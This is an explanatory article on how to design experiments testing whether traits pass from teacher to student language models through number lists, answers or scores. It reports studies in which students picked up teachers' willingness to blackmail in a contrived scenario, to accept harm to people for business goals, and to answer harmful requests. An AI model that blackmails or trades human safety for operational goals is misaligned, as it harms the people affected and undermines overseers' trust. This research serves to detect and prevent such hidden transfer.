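# Designing experiments that test whether a trait transfers between models

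## What a trait-transfer experiment tests

A trait-transfer experiment tests whether one AI model (the student) picks up a behavioural tendency, or trait, from another (the teacher) by training on data that the teacher wrote, scored or selected. The trait may be trivial, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal, or serious, such as a willingness to blackmail.

The current line of work starts from a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, which Nature published in 2026. They reported that a student model could pick up its teacher model's favourite animal by training only on lists of numbers the teacher had written. They called this subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through carrier data (the material the student trains on) that has no meaningful connection to the trait.

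### Models, fine-tuning and distillation

The models in these experiments are mostly language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model more briefly on a narrower set of examples. A system prompt is an instruction at the start of the conversation that changes the model's behaviour without training, and its effect lasts only until someone removes it.

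Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many transfer experiments use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W₀, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, the model after training uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the width they share, and α scales the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 holds 64,000.

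Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Developers use it to give smaller or cheaper models the teacher's skill. A transfer experiment tests whether the student also picked up any of the teacher's other traits.

### The number-sequence protocol

Most later studies copy or adapt Cloud and colleagues' number experiment. The commercial fine-tuning service used for their main results has since closed, so *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. It also lists the settings in full.

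The researchers start with a single model, such as Qwen2.5-7B. To make the teacher, they add a system prompt containing "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and a little more like it. They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. The teacher writes 30,000 replies. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers, separates the numbers incorrectly, or is too long. The researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining replies so that every teacher supplies the same amount of data.

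The student starts as a fresh copy of the same model and is not given the sentence about owls. The researchers train it on the 10,000 sequences with a rank-8 LoRA add-on, making three passes through the data, or about 450 weight updates. They repeat this training with five seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). Then they ask the student 50 versions of a question like "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how often it names the owl. They also train a control student the same way on numbers the model generated without the owl prompt.

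The largest effect they report is for a politician, Donald Trump. Control students built on Qwen named him in about 0.06% of answers, while students of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A casual reader would not notice the preference in the numbers. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. The protocol does not always work. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

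### What counts as transfer

A causal claim stands behind these percentages, and it is worth stating exactly. A trait has transferred if the student shows more of it than the same student would show after identical training on data from a teacher that lacked only that trait. In symbols, if D₁ is the data from the teacher with the trait and D₀ the data from the otherwise identical teacher without it,

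transfer = P(trait | student trained on D₁) − P(trait | student trained on D₀).

This is stricter than comparing the student before and after training. Fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's answers to open questions, so a student may name owls more often for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference for them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) measured this drift by training each student twice from the same weights, under two judge models that preferred different animals. The standard deviation of the shift common to both runs was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal from the judge's preferred animal.

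"Identical training" means matching more than the number of examples. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students at LoRA rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The students named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt, not far above the 8.9% measured before training. Two students with the same teacher can look very different if they differ in test prompt or LoRA rank.

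Researchers can reset a student to its original weights and train it again on other data, whereas a drug trial cannot give a patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point. The hard part is building a teacher that differs only in the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of comparison. Some students were trained on numbers from a teacher told to love cats, and others on numbers from a teacher told to hate them. Each student was then asked which animal it loves. The original model named a cat in 8% of answers, students of the cat-loving teacher in 42%, and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%. The cat-loving teacher's students were therefore 34 percentage points above the original model but only 3 points above the cat-hating teacher's students, which suggests that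 they mostly picked up the topic of cats and very little of the liking for them.

That result does not hold for every trait. In the same study, students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, against 3% for students of a teacher that hated it, so the attitude did transfer. An experiment that compares the student only with the untrained model cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

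Researchers also need to name the trait before the test begins. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) defines subliminal learning as occurring when the teacher's trait becomes more probable in the student. The paper examined 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher that favoured one colour sometimes raised the probability of a different, related colour in the student by more than that of its own. A researcher who could pick whichever colour rose most after seeing the results would find transfer rather easily.

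### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that a student "caught" a trait from a teacher may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is the transfer claim just defined. The second, the clean-data claim, is that the trait passed through data containing nothing that expresses or hints at it. The third, the mechanism claim, is that a particular process inside the models carried it.

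Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers came from one of four sources: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the original Olmo set. When trained on Gemini's answers, the student blackmailed in a contrived test scenario and doubted that the year was really 2026. Both habits largely disappeared with the other answers.

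The student and the prompts were the same throughout, so the answers must have caused the difference. That is good evidence for transfer, although Kimi and GLM differ from Gemini in many ways besides their readiness to blackmail.

The experiment does not settle whether clean data can transfer a trait. Google DeepMind identified 540 prompts on which the Gemini or Olmo answer involved role play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. Gemini's answers to the remaining 9,460 prompts were therefore enough to produce the behaviour. Nobody knows what in them was responsible, and Google DeepMind did not narrow its seven candidate explanations to one. The filter may have missed faint instances of role play, or the student may have inferred from the general manner of the answers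 what sort of assistant it was supposed to be and adopted the rest of that character.

The mechanism is even less certain. Subliminal learning was one of the seven possible explanations, but the team judged it unlikely, partly because teacher and student had started from different weights. The scores did not fit simple copying of traits either, because the students blackmailed more than their teachers and were less confused about the date.

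Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern with public models from two different families. A student that blackmailed in 4.7% of trials did so in about 26% after training on answers from Gemma 4, a model that blackmails nearly every time. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while having another model rewrite the answers to those prompts lowered it to 8.7%. Here too, it is hard to doubt that the trait transferred, but how it did so is unknown.

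Number sequences make the claim that the data is clean much stronger, because a list of three-digit numbers has little room for hints about owls. Several mechanisms could still explain why a student trained on them comes to prefer owls. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues found transfer without the entangled tokens and traced the signal to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the system prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

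All three accounts predict the same answer to the favourite-animal question, so asking it more often cannot show which is right. Blank and colleagues instead intervened on the models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, with the system prompt still in place, the students no longer picked up the trait. When they removed the prompt and added only the vector, the students picked up the trait again. Undoing the corresponding change inside a trained student removed over half of the trait behaviour. This is the right sort of evidence for a mechanism, though something else may also contribute to the behaviour.

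### Teachers that write nothing

A teacher can also influence a student without supplying any text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge model then calculated how much more probable each list became when the judge was given a system prompt expressing love for a particular animal, such as lions. The list with the largest gain became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest gain became the rejected answer. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal relative to a control, and training on the reversed choices moved it away. The effect was weakest for pandas.

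In an experiment closer to current practice, Kim and Choi used the judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the student learns only from its own attempts. They found transfer in 17 of the 46 combinations of student, judge, carrier and animal pair that they could test. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise reports that misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, can pass to a student when the teacher only scores tokens the student has written.

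Another route is to select training data from an existing dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, which picks items by how well they agree with a teacher under a trait prompt. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers, estimated how far each one would push a model towards a chosen animal, and changed the animal the model named just by leaving selected numbers out of the training.

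### Why developers need the answer

Developers now routinely train models on other models' answers and scores, and they usually check those answers for quality. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested how well such checks keep a teacher model's traits from passing to its students. They made two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people for a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, none of which dealt with harmful requests. They then trained three smaller models on these answers and tested them on scenarios that set an operational goal against human safety. Qwen2.5-7B students avoided the harmful option in 59% of cases when trained on the cautious teacher's answers and in 31% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. The effect was weaker with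 a second family of teachers, and one student barely showed it.

How a developer should respond to such a result depends on which of the three claims is true. If trait content survives in the data, a better filter may remove it. If the data are clean, filtering won't help, and the developer has to replace the answers or change the teacher. If transfer requires shared weights, a teacher from another family would be safe, but two of Tang and Yen's three students, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, shifted even though they came from different families than their Qwen teacher.

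## Choosing a teacher and checking that it has the trait

Tang and Yen could compare a cautious teacher with a harm-accepting one only because they had built both from the same model. But if a teacher barely has the trait, or has it but leaves no trace of it in the carrier data, the student has little or nothing to learn it from, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the trait can transfer.

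### Four ways to obtain a teacher

The easiest teacher to set up is a model with a system prompt. Its weights stay identical to the student's, and changing one sentence produces a matching control. The trait can also be strong. When Blank and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats, students trained on its numbers named the cat in 67.7% of answers on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model. But few developers distil from a model that has been told to love an animal. Besides creating a preference, this prompt instructed the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", which encourages it to put cats into the data.

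Fine-tuning puts the trait into the weights, which is closer to how a real teacher would acquire it. Blank and colleagues made a second cat-loving teacher by fine-tuning the same model on 400 questions and answers. Its students named the cat in only 19.2% of answers, even after nine passes through the data. The lower rate may be due to a weaker preference in the teacher as well as the change of method.

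The bigger worry with fine-tuning is that the model also learns whatever else its examples have in common. Tang and Yen saw this in a pilot. They trained a teacher to agree or disagree with short statements expressing an undesirable personality, and the share of test scenarios in which it accepted harm to people rose from 47% to 74%. In a control model trained to agree or disagree with statements unrelated to safety or personality, the share rose to 65%. The format alone therefore accounted for 68% of the teacher's increase, or 59% when the models reasoned before answering.

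A steering vector gives the researcher a dial. The usual recipe is to average the model's internal activations over prompts that bring out the trait, subtract the average over prompts that do not, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's activation at some layer, v is the vector and α is the strength. One model can then serve as a whole series of teachers, from barely affected to extreme. Too large an α damages the text, and real teachers do not acquire their traits this way.

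The most realistic teacher is a released model that already has the trait, as in the blackmail experiments with Gemini and Gemma. However, the researcher cannot adjust the strength of the trait and has no version of the model that lacks only the trait. The researcher can also test only traits that available models show. If none of the candidate teachers is confused about the date, for example, none of them can be used to test whether date confusion transfers.

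### The manipulation check

Researchers should measure the trait in the teacher before they train any student. Experimental psychologists call this a manipulation check. Researchers give the teacher and the unmodified model the same test that they will later give the students, and the difference between the two scores is the size of the manipulation.

Tang and Yen checked their teachers on ManagerBench, the same set of goal-against-safety scenarios they later used to test the students. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided the harmful option in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. A fourth version, given the same kind of training on neutral choices such as whether to give distances in metres or feet, scored 48.6%. This was not significantly different from the unmodified model, so in this case the training format did not explain the other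 versions' changes in behaviour.

Tang and Yen also tested for changes that the training should not have caused. No version differed significantly from the unmodified model on knowledge questions, instruction following or compliance with harmful requests. The harm-avoiding version did take the practical option somewhat less often when only property was at risk (87% against 92%), so part of its caution may have been general. Another candidate, trained on personality statements rewritten in the new format, did not differ significantly from the unmodified model in harm avoidance, and they did not use it to generate student data.

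Skipping the check makes a null result hard to read. Suppose a student takes on a fraction τ of whatever change the researcher made to the teacher. Then

expected change in student = τ × change in teacher.

If the teacher's score moved by 8 percentage points and τ is a quarter, the student's should move by 2 points, which a test of a few hundred questions will usually miss. The experimenter would then see no transfer, even though a quarter of the teacher's change transferred. If the teacher's score had moved by 80 points, the same τ would give a change of 20 points, which that test would easily detect.

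If a steering vector gives the teacher its trait, the researcher can check for the trait by building a calibration curve. They set the vector to several strengths and, at each one, measure how strongly the trait's direction is active inside the model and how often the model shows the trait. The curve shows whether the test can detect the trait. The researcher can also use it to estimate how often a student will show the trait if its activations have shifted by a given amount in that direction.

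One experimenter drew such curves for PolyPythias, a suite of small pretrained models that suit steering better than prompting because they have not been trained to follow instructions. For traits related to business, politics and entertainment, the behaviour increased with the internal activation. For a candidate trait called "panicked", stronger activation had no effect on measured behaviour, so the experimenter judged that the study could leave it out. Either the vector had failed to capture panic or the behavioural test could not detect it, and in both cases a null result in a student would have been uninformative. It is legitimate to reject a trait on these grounds before training any student, but rejecting it afterwards because it did not transfer would bias the results towards success.

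A high rate on the curve can also be misleading. Blank and colleagues found that a strongly steered model named the target animal whatever they asked, even when the question was about its least favourite. They therefore added such negative questions to the test, and reported the steering strength at which the model named the target animal most often on ordinary questions while naming it less than 10% of the time on negative ones.

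### Having a trait and expressing it in the data

A teacher can pass the manipulation check and still fail to transmit the trait. The check uses questions about the trait, but the student is trained only on number lists, code or scores, so the trait can transfer only if it changes those.

When the teacher writes text, a simple test is to compare how well a model predicts that text with and without the trait prompt. Blank and colleagues did this for the cat-loving teacher's number sequences. The average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so lower means better predicted) was 0.727 without the cat prompt and about 0.586 with it. The prompt clearly affects the numbers, but some of the difference could come from having an extra instruction in the context, whatever its subject.

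Kim and Choi separate the two with a measure they call emission. Their teachers are judges that score lists of invented words or numbers written by the student. They made eight versions of each judge, using different prompt wordings or different fine-tuning seeds, and collected scores for the same set of lists before any training. Emission compares two kinds of disagreement:

Λ = log(V_diff / V_same).

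V_diff is the average spread of the score differences between judges that prefer different animals, and V_same is the same quantity for judges that prefer the same animal. Λ compares the two, and a value of zero means that changing the animal affects the scores no more than changing the wording or the seed. Λ averaged 0.33 for invented words, so judges with different animals disagreed about 40% more than judges with the same animal. For numbers it averaged 0.10, or about 10% more disagreement. Emission was reliably positive in 45 of the 46 combinations that could be tested.

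Kim and Choi's most useful result for choosing a teacher is that a judge can hold a preference while emitting little of it. Their original fine-tuned judges had learned from questions about a single favourite animal. They trained a second set on comparisons that named both animals in the same words, with only the preference reversed. These judges still preferred the right animal on comparisons they had not seen in training, so they passed a manipulation check. Yet in the three combinations tested, their emission was between 0.05 and 0.08, against 0.19 to 0.21 for the originals. Their students changed during training, but not towards the judge's animal. Someone who had tested only the second set could have concluded that a judge's animal preference does not pass through its scores. The two sets of training questions also differed in structure, so it is unclear which difference weakened the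 emission.

A judge with strong emission may still be expressing something other than its attitude. Among invented words, the judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they favoured larger or smaller values depending on the animal, and this bias largely remained when Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the prompt. Across twelve animals, the biases under the two prompts correlated at 0.86 in the Llama model and 0.75 in the Qwen model. A direct question would distinguish a judge told to love sloths from one told to hate them, but their scores on number lists would be similar. This fits the earlier finding that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats almost as often as students of a cat-loving one.

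Emission before training is useful as a diagnostic but predicts transfer poorly. Combinations with above-median emission did not transfer more than those with below-median emission. Judges from a different model family than the student emitted about as strongly as the student's own model, but none produced established transfer. In one combination, emission was indistinguishable from zero at the start, but transfer still occurred because emission grew as the student began to write different lists.

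### Which prompts a student can learn

Blank and colleagues explain more specifically why some prompted teachers fail. They argue that the student learns a steering vector. If so, a trait should transfer only when a vector captures what the prompt does.

For each of 16 animals, they measured the average shift that the "you love" prompt caused in the model's activations while it worked on number prompts. They then removed the prompt, added only that shift, and counted how often the steered model named the animal. Separately, they ran the full transfer experiment for each animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steering and transfer rates had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the steered model never named the animal, and students did not learn the preference either. Results were similar for Llama and OLMo models.

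The peacock looked like an exception at first because steering towards it worked well, but students had not picked it up after two passes through the data. After ten passes, they showed the trait at a rate close to the steering rate. Without the steering result, the two-pass experiment would have looked like evidence that the trait does not transfer, when the training had only been too short.

The students that showed no new preference may still have learned something. In another experiment, Blank and colleagues used steering vectors, some of them random, instead of a prompt, and trained students on the number sequences the teachers produced. Every student's activations moved in the direction of its teacher's vector, even when the vector was random. The students' behaviour changed only when the vector had a clear effect on the teacher, as with vectors for happiness or talking like a pirate.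 Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang produced the style in less than 20% of the teacher's answers, and students did not acquire it. An experiment with a weak teacher can therefore find no change in the student's behaviour even when the teacher's internal state has been transmitted.

The steering test needs no student training, so screening traits with it takes little compute. However, the evidence for it is a correlation across a small set of animals, and part of that correlation may arise simply because animals that a model already tends to name are easier both to steer towards and to learn.

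### Varying the strength of the trait

Using several teachers that have the trait to different degrees shows whether the student's behaviour follows the teacher's. A single teacher can't show this because it gives only one data point. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) varies the teacher's willingness to answer harmful requests in this way.

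König and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts. Steering with a negative strength α pushes the model away from refusing. The teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts at each of five strengths. They discarded broken answers and kept only the prompts that the teacher had answered properly both with and without steering. For each model family, they trained five students on steered answers and one control student on unsteered answers. They then gave every teacher and student 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were unsafe.

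They summarise each result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate).

Zero means no transfer, and one means the student changed as much as the teacher. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| | No steering (control) | α = −0.10 | α = −0.15 | α = −0.20 | α = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
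| Llama student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The table leaves out the weakest setting, −0.05, which shows why the ratio is unreliable when the teacher has hardly changed. The Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 5%, and its student's rate was 7% against the control's 6%. The resulting ratio of 1.00 would indicate complete transfer, but each difference is only one answer. König and colleagues also call the ratios at this setting unreliable.

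The paper concludes that transfer rises steadily in Qwen, while in Llama it starts only above a threshold. The evidence for a threshold comes mostly from one setting. If the Llama student had absorbed a quarter of its teacher's change at every setting, as it did at −0.20, it would have given about 5 unsafe answers at −0.10 and 13 at −0.15, but it gave 1 and 5. The gap at −0.10 is too small to mean much. The gap at −0.15 is better evidence, though it comes from a single student.

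König and colleagues did not scale the two models' steering vectors to a common length, so the same α may be a stronger push in one model than in the other. Qwen's transfer at the same values of α therefore does not rule out weak steering as the explanation for Llama's threshold, although they argue that it does. Matching teachers on behaviour is safer. The Llama teacher that gave 45% unsafe answers raised its student 3 points above the control, and the Qwen teacher that gave 59% raised its student by 19, so the families do seem to differ.

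At the top of the range, the ratio rises partly because the teacher's score was already near its maximum. Between the last two settings, the Qwen teacher moved from 83% to 92%, while its student moved from 41% to 60%. The strongest steering also made 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs degenerate, so König and colleagues treat −0.20, where the figure was 1%, as the most reliable setting. They did not train students on answers from a teacher steered in a random direction, so some of the students' lost caution could be a general effect of learning from a disturbed model.

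### Opposed teachers

Another design trains two teachers in opposite directions. Tang and Yen had Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, write 22 scenarios that stop at a decision, each with a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding continuation. They used the same scenarios to train one teacher towards the harm-accepting continuations and the other towards the harm-avoiding ones. During training, they artificially pushed each teacher's activations towards the opposite choice, so that it had to learn to keep its disposition despite the disturbance. They used the unmodified model as a third teacher and repeated the procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

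The table gives the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which each model avoided harm.

| Model tested | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B teachers themselves** | – | 25% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B student | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |
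| **Mistral-Small teachers themselves** | – | 21% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35% | 31% | 27% | 44% |
| Ministral-8B student | 14% | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24% | 30% | 31% | 31% |

The Ministral and Granite students avoided harm more often after learning from any of the three Qwen teachers, but the increase was smallest with the harm-accepting teacher. A before-and-after comparison for that teacher alone would suggest that it made the students safer, so finding the effect of the disposition requires comparing students of different teachers.

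Comparing each modified teacher with the unmodified one separates their effects. For the Qwen2.5-7B student, the harm-accepting teacher lowered harm avoidance by 15 points relative to the unmodified teacher, and the harm-avoiding teacher raised it by 13. The teachers themselves had moved by 26 and 6 points, respectively, so König and colleagues' method gives transfer ratios of about 0.6 and 2.3. Each ratio compares two test scores and is not the fraction of the trait that transferred. A student can move further than its teacher did, so a small shift in the manipulation check does not guarantee a small effect in the student.

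The check also helps to interpret the weaker Mistral results. The two modified Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, close to the 31 points between the Qwen pair. The Mistral teachers' students differed by 14 points, 6 points and less than 1 point. A failed manipulation therefore cannot explain the near-zero result for Granite, and Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

The large effects held up when Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the modified Qwen teachers with two more seeds. The gap between the opposed students ranged from 19 to 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 24 for Granite. The students showed no consistent difference in refusing harmful requests, as one would expect, since their teachers did not differ in this either.

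The third, unmodified teacher was useful again when the teachers only scored the students' own answers. Qwen2.5-7B then avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios under the harm-accepting teacher, 35.5% under the unmodified one and 35.8% under the harm-avoiding one. Nearly all of the difference between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers therefore came from the harm-accepting teacher lowering the rate.

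The unmodified teachers also provide a small test of whether a natural trait transfers. As released, Qwen3-32B avoids harm more often than Mistral-Small, and all three students avoided harm more often after learning from it. But the two models also differ in size, training and style, any of which could have affected the students, so the modified pairs give much stronger evidence about the disposition itself.

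Tang and Yen then looked for the positions in the text where the opposed teachers differ. Given the same preceding text, the two Qwen teachers would choose a different next token at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training removed 59% of the gap between opposed students for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not noticeably shrink the gap.

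Having another model paraphrase every answer did not remove the effect either, and it added a new one. Compared with its score before distillation, the Qwen2.5-7B student became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding when Ministral reworded the unmodified teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite did. A model that paraphrases the data is in effect a second teacher, so it needs its own manipulation check.

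## Choosing the traits and allowing for how common they already are

A poorly chosen trait can produce almost no visible effect, even if the teacher has it strongly and it shows in the teacher's data. Without any encouragement, one OpenAI model named the dolphin as its favourite animal in a third of its answers and the fly in almost none. The same influence from a teacher would produce very different numbers for these two animals. The baseline rate therefore affects which traits are worth testing and how researchers should report the results.

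### Points, ratios and the baseline rate

Suppose one teacher raises the share of answers naming the cat from 20% to 40%, and another raises the share naming the newt from 0.1% to about 0.27%. The cat has gained 20 percentage points and the newt only 0.17. Yet in terms of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), the two changes are equal. Both animals' odds have grown by a factor of about 2.67, so the log-odds ratio,

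log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

is about 0.98 in each case.

The log-odds ratio is a natural scale because a language model computes a score for every possible token and makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If training adds δ to one answer's score and leaves the others unchanged, that answer's log-odds rise by exactly δ, whatever its starting probability p. For a small δ, its probability changes by roughly p(1 − p)δ, which is a quarter of δ for an answer at 50% and a thousandth of δ for one at 0.1%. The log-odds shift is only approximately δ for a rate averaged over 50 differently worded questions, and training may not shift the scores by the same amount for every trait.

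The choice of scale can change the ranking of real results. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, either with a system prompt expressing love for an animal or with no system prompt. They then trained fresh copies of the model on the paraphrases and asked each copy for its favourite animal 10,000 times. The first four columns below give their results, and the last two convert them to odds.

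| Animal | Control student | Student of animal-loving teacher | Change in points | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| Eagle | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| Owl | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Elephant | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Wolf | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 | 1.7 | 0.50 |

In percentage points, the effects rank in the same order as the baseline rates, and the eagle's effect is five times the wolf's. In log-odds, the wolf's effect is close behind the eagle's and well ahead of the owl's, which was not statistically significant. Popular animals seem to transfer best when the effects are measured in points, but much of that pattern comes from the scale.

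Trump's rise in Qwen, from 0.06% to 78%, is very large on either scale. Van der Weijden and colleagues put the log-odds ratio at about 8.6, which means the odds grew several thousandfold. But that ratio depends heavily on the 0.06%, which is 3 answers out of 5,000. With 2 such answers the log-odds ratio would have been about 9.1, with 4 about 8.4, and with none infinite.

This instability is one form of floor effect. When a trait is very rare, even a real change in the student may alter too few answers to detect. Gisler and colleagues tested a fly-loving teacher because flies have such a low baseline, and they used a different paraphrasing instruction for it. The control student named the fly in 0.3% of answers and the teacher's student in 0.4%, or roughly 30 and 40 answers out of 10,000. Going by these figures alone, the odds grew by about a third, as they did for the elephant. But the confidence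 interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to +0.3 percentage points, so the result cannot show whether the preference transferred.

Ratios, like differences in percentage points, need a control student as their baseline. The untrained model named the fly in only 0.06% of answers. Researchers using it as the baseline would have attributed a nearly sevenfold increase to the fly-loving teacher, although most of that increase also appeared in the control student.

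Ceiling effects hide transfer when a trait is already so common that it has little room to grow. An answer that control students give 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, and a student that already has the trait from pretraining may start near the ceiling. Limiting the possible answers can also create a ceiling. Magistrali and colleagues tested students with multiple-choice questions, and added the phoenix and the penguin to the three target animals as answer choices, partly so that students would not pick a target too easily.

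A very common answer can also become less likely during training, whatever the teacher prefers. Xingyu Zhao and Yiqiao Zhong, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, scored 30 colour names as answers to favourite-colour questions. Before training, "blue" had 88.5% of the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to those 30 names. After 43 of the 471 training updates, the log-probability of "blue" had fallen in 29 of the 30 students, including the one whose teacher preferred blue.

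Researchers disagree about whether a trait's baseline affects transfer itself or only its measurement. Magistrali and colleagues chose cat, lion and panda because their judge model already showed a measurable preference for them, and guessed that stronger prior preferences transfer better. Kim and Choi found that the student's training signal acts more strongly on the less probable of two animal names. Both could be true if rare answers move further in log-probability while common ones gain more percentage points. Magistrali and colleagues' guess concerns the judge's preference rather than the student's, but they could not separate the two because they used the same model for both roles.

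Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how often a deployed model will misbehave, because they measure the share of answers that changed. Log-odds ratios are better for comparing traits with different baselines, or for testing whether two teachers had equally strong effects on their students. When the baseline is very low or very high, researchers should report both, since either alone can mislead. They should always report the two rates and the number of answers behind them, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

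### How researchers pick their traits

Researchers have so far chosen most traits for convenience. Cloud and colleagues used animals and trees, and later studies largely kept the animals because the questions and code already existed. Gisler and colleagues tested animals that GPT-4.1 nano already ranked near the top. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) covers animals plus a small study of trees and colours, and describes this as a narrow definition of bias. Using popular animals avoids floor effects, but the results may not hold for rare preferences, let alone for traits such as a tendency to deceive.

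Van der Weijden and colleagues sampled more deliberately when they added actors and politicians. They asked the models for their favourites, then took two names from the most common answers, two from the middle of the distribution and two from the rare end. They also spread the names across North America, Europe and Asia. This gives a range of baselines within each category, although they acknowledge that their own judgement still shaped the list.

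In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, preferences for politicians shifted significantly more than preferences for animals. Preferences for actors also tended to shift more, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that models may represent socially loaded figures more distinctively, which would make a preference for them easier to transmit. Baseline rates could also explain the difference. The researchers compared categories by log-odds ratio, which can become very large for a name the control student almost never gives, and they deliberately included rarely named politicians, while their ten animals came from the original study. Comparing politicians and animals with similar control rates would help to separate these explanations.

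Qwen declined to name a favourite politician about 20% to 25% of the time, both before training and after control training, but less often after learning from a teacher that favoured a particular politician. Some of the increase in how often it named a given politician may therefore come from fewer refusals, though this could explain only a small part of the increase for Trump.

The three declines in Qwen, for the elephant, the dog and the tiger, are harder to explain. Training on numbers may account for part of these declines by making some common animals less popular. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, a pairing in which preferences did not transfer, preference for the dog fell from 10.1% to 5.2% under a dog-loving teacher, and preference for the tiger fell from 8.4% to 2.6% under a tiger-loving one. This effect can't be the whole explanation,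 because van der Weijden and colleagues' control students had also trained on numbers.

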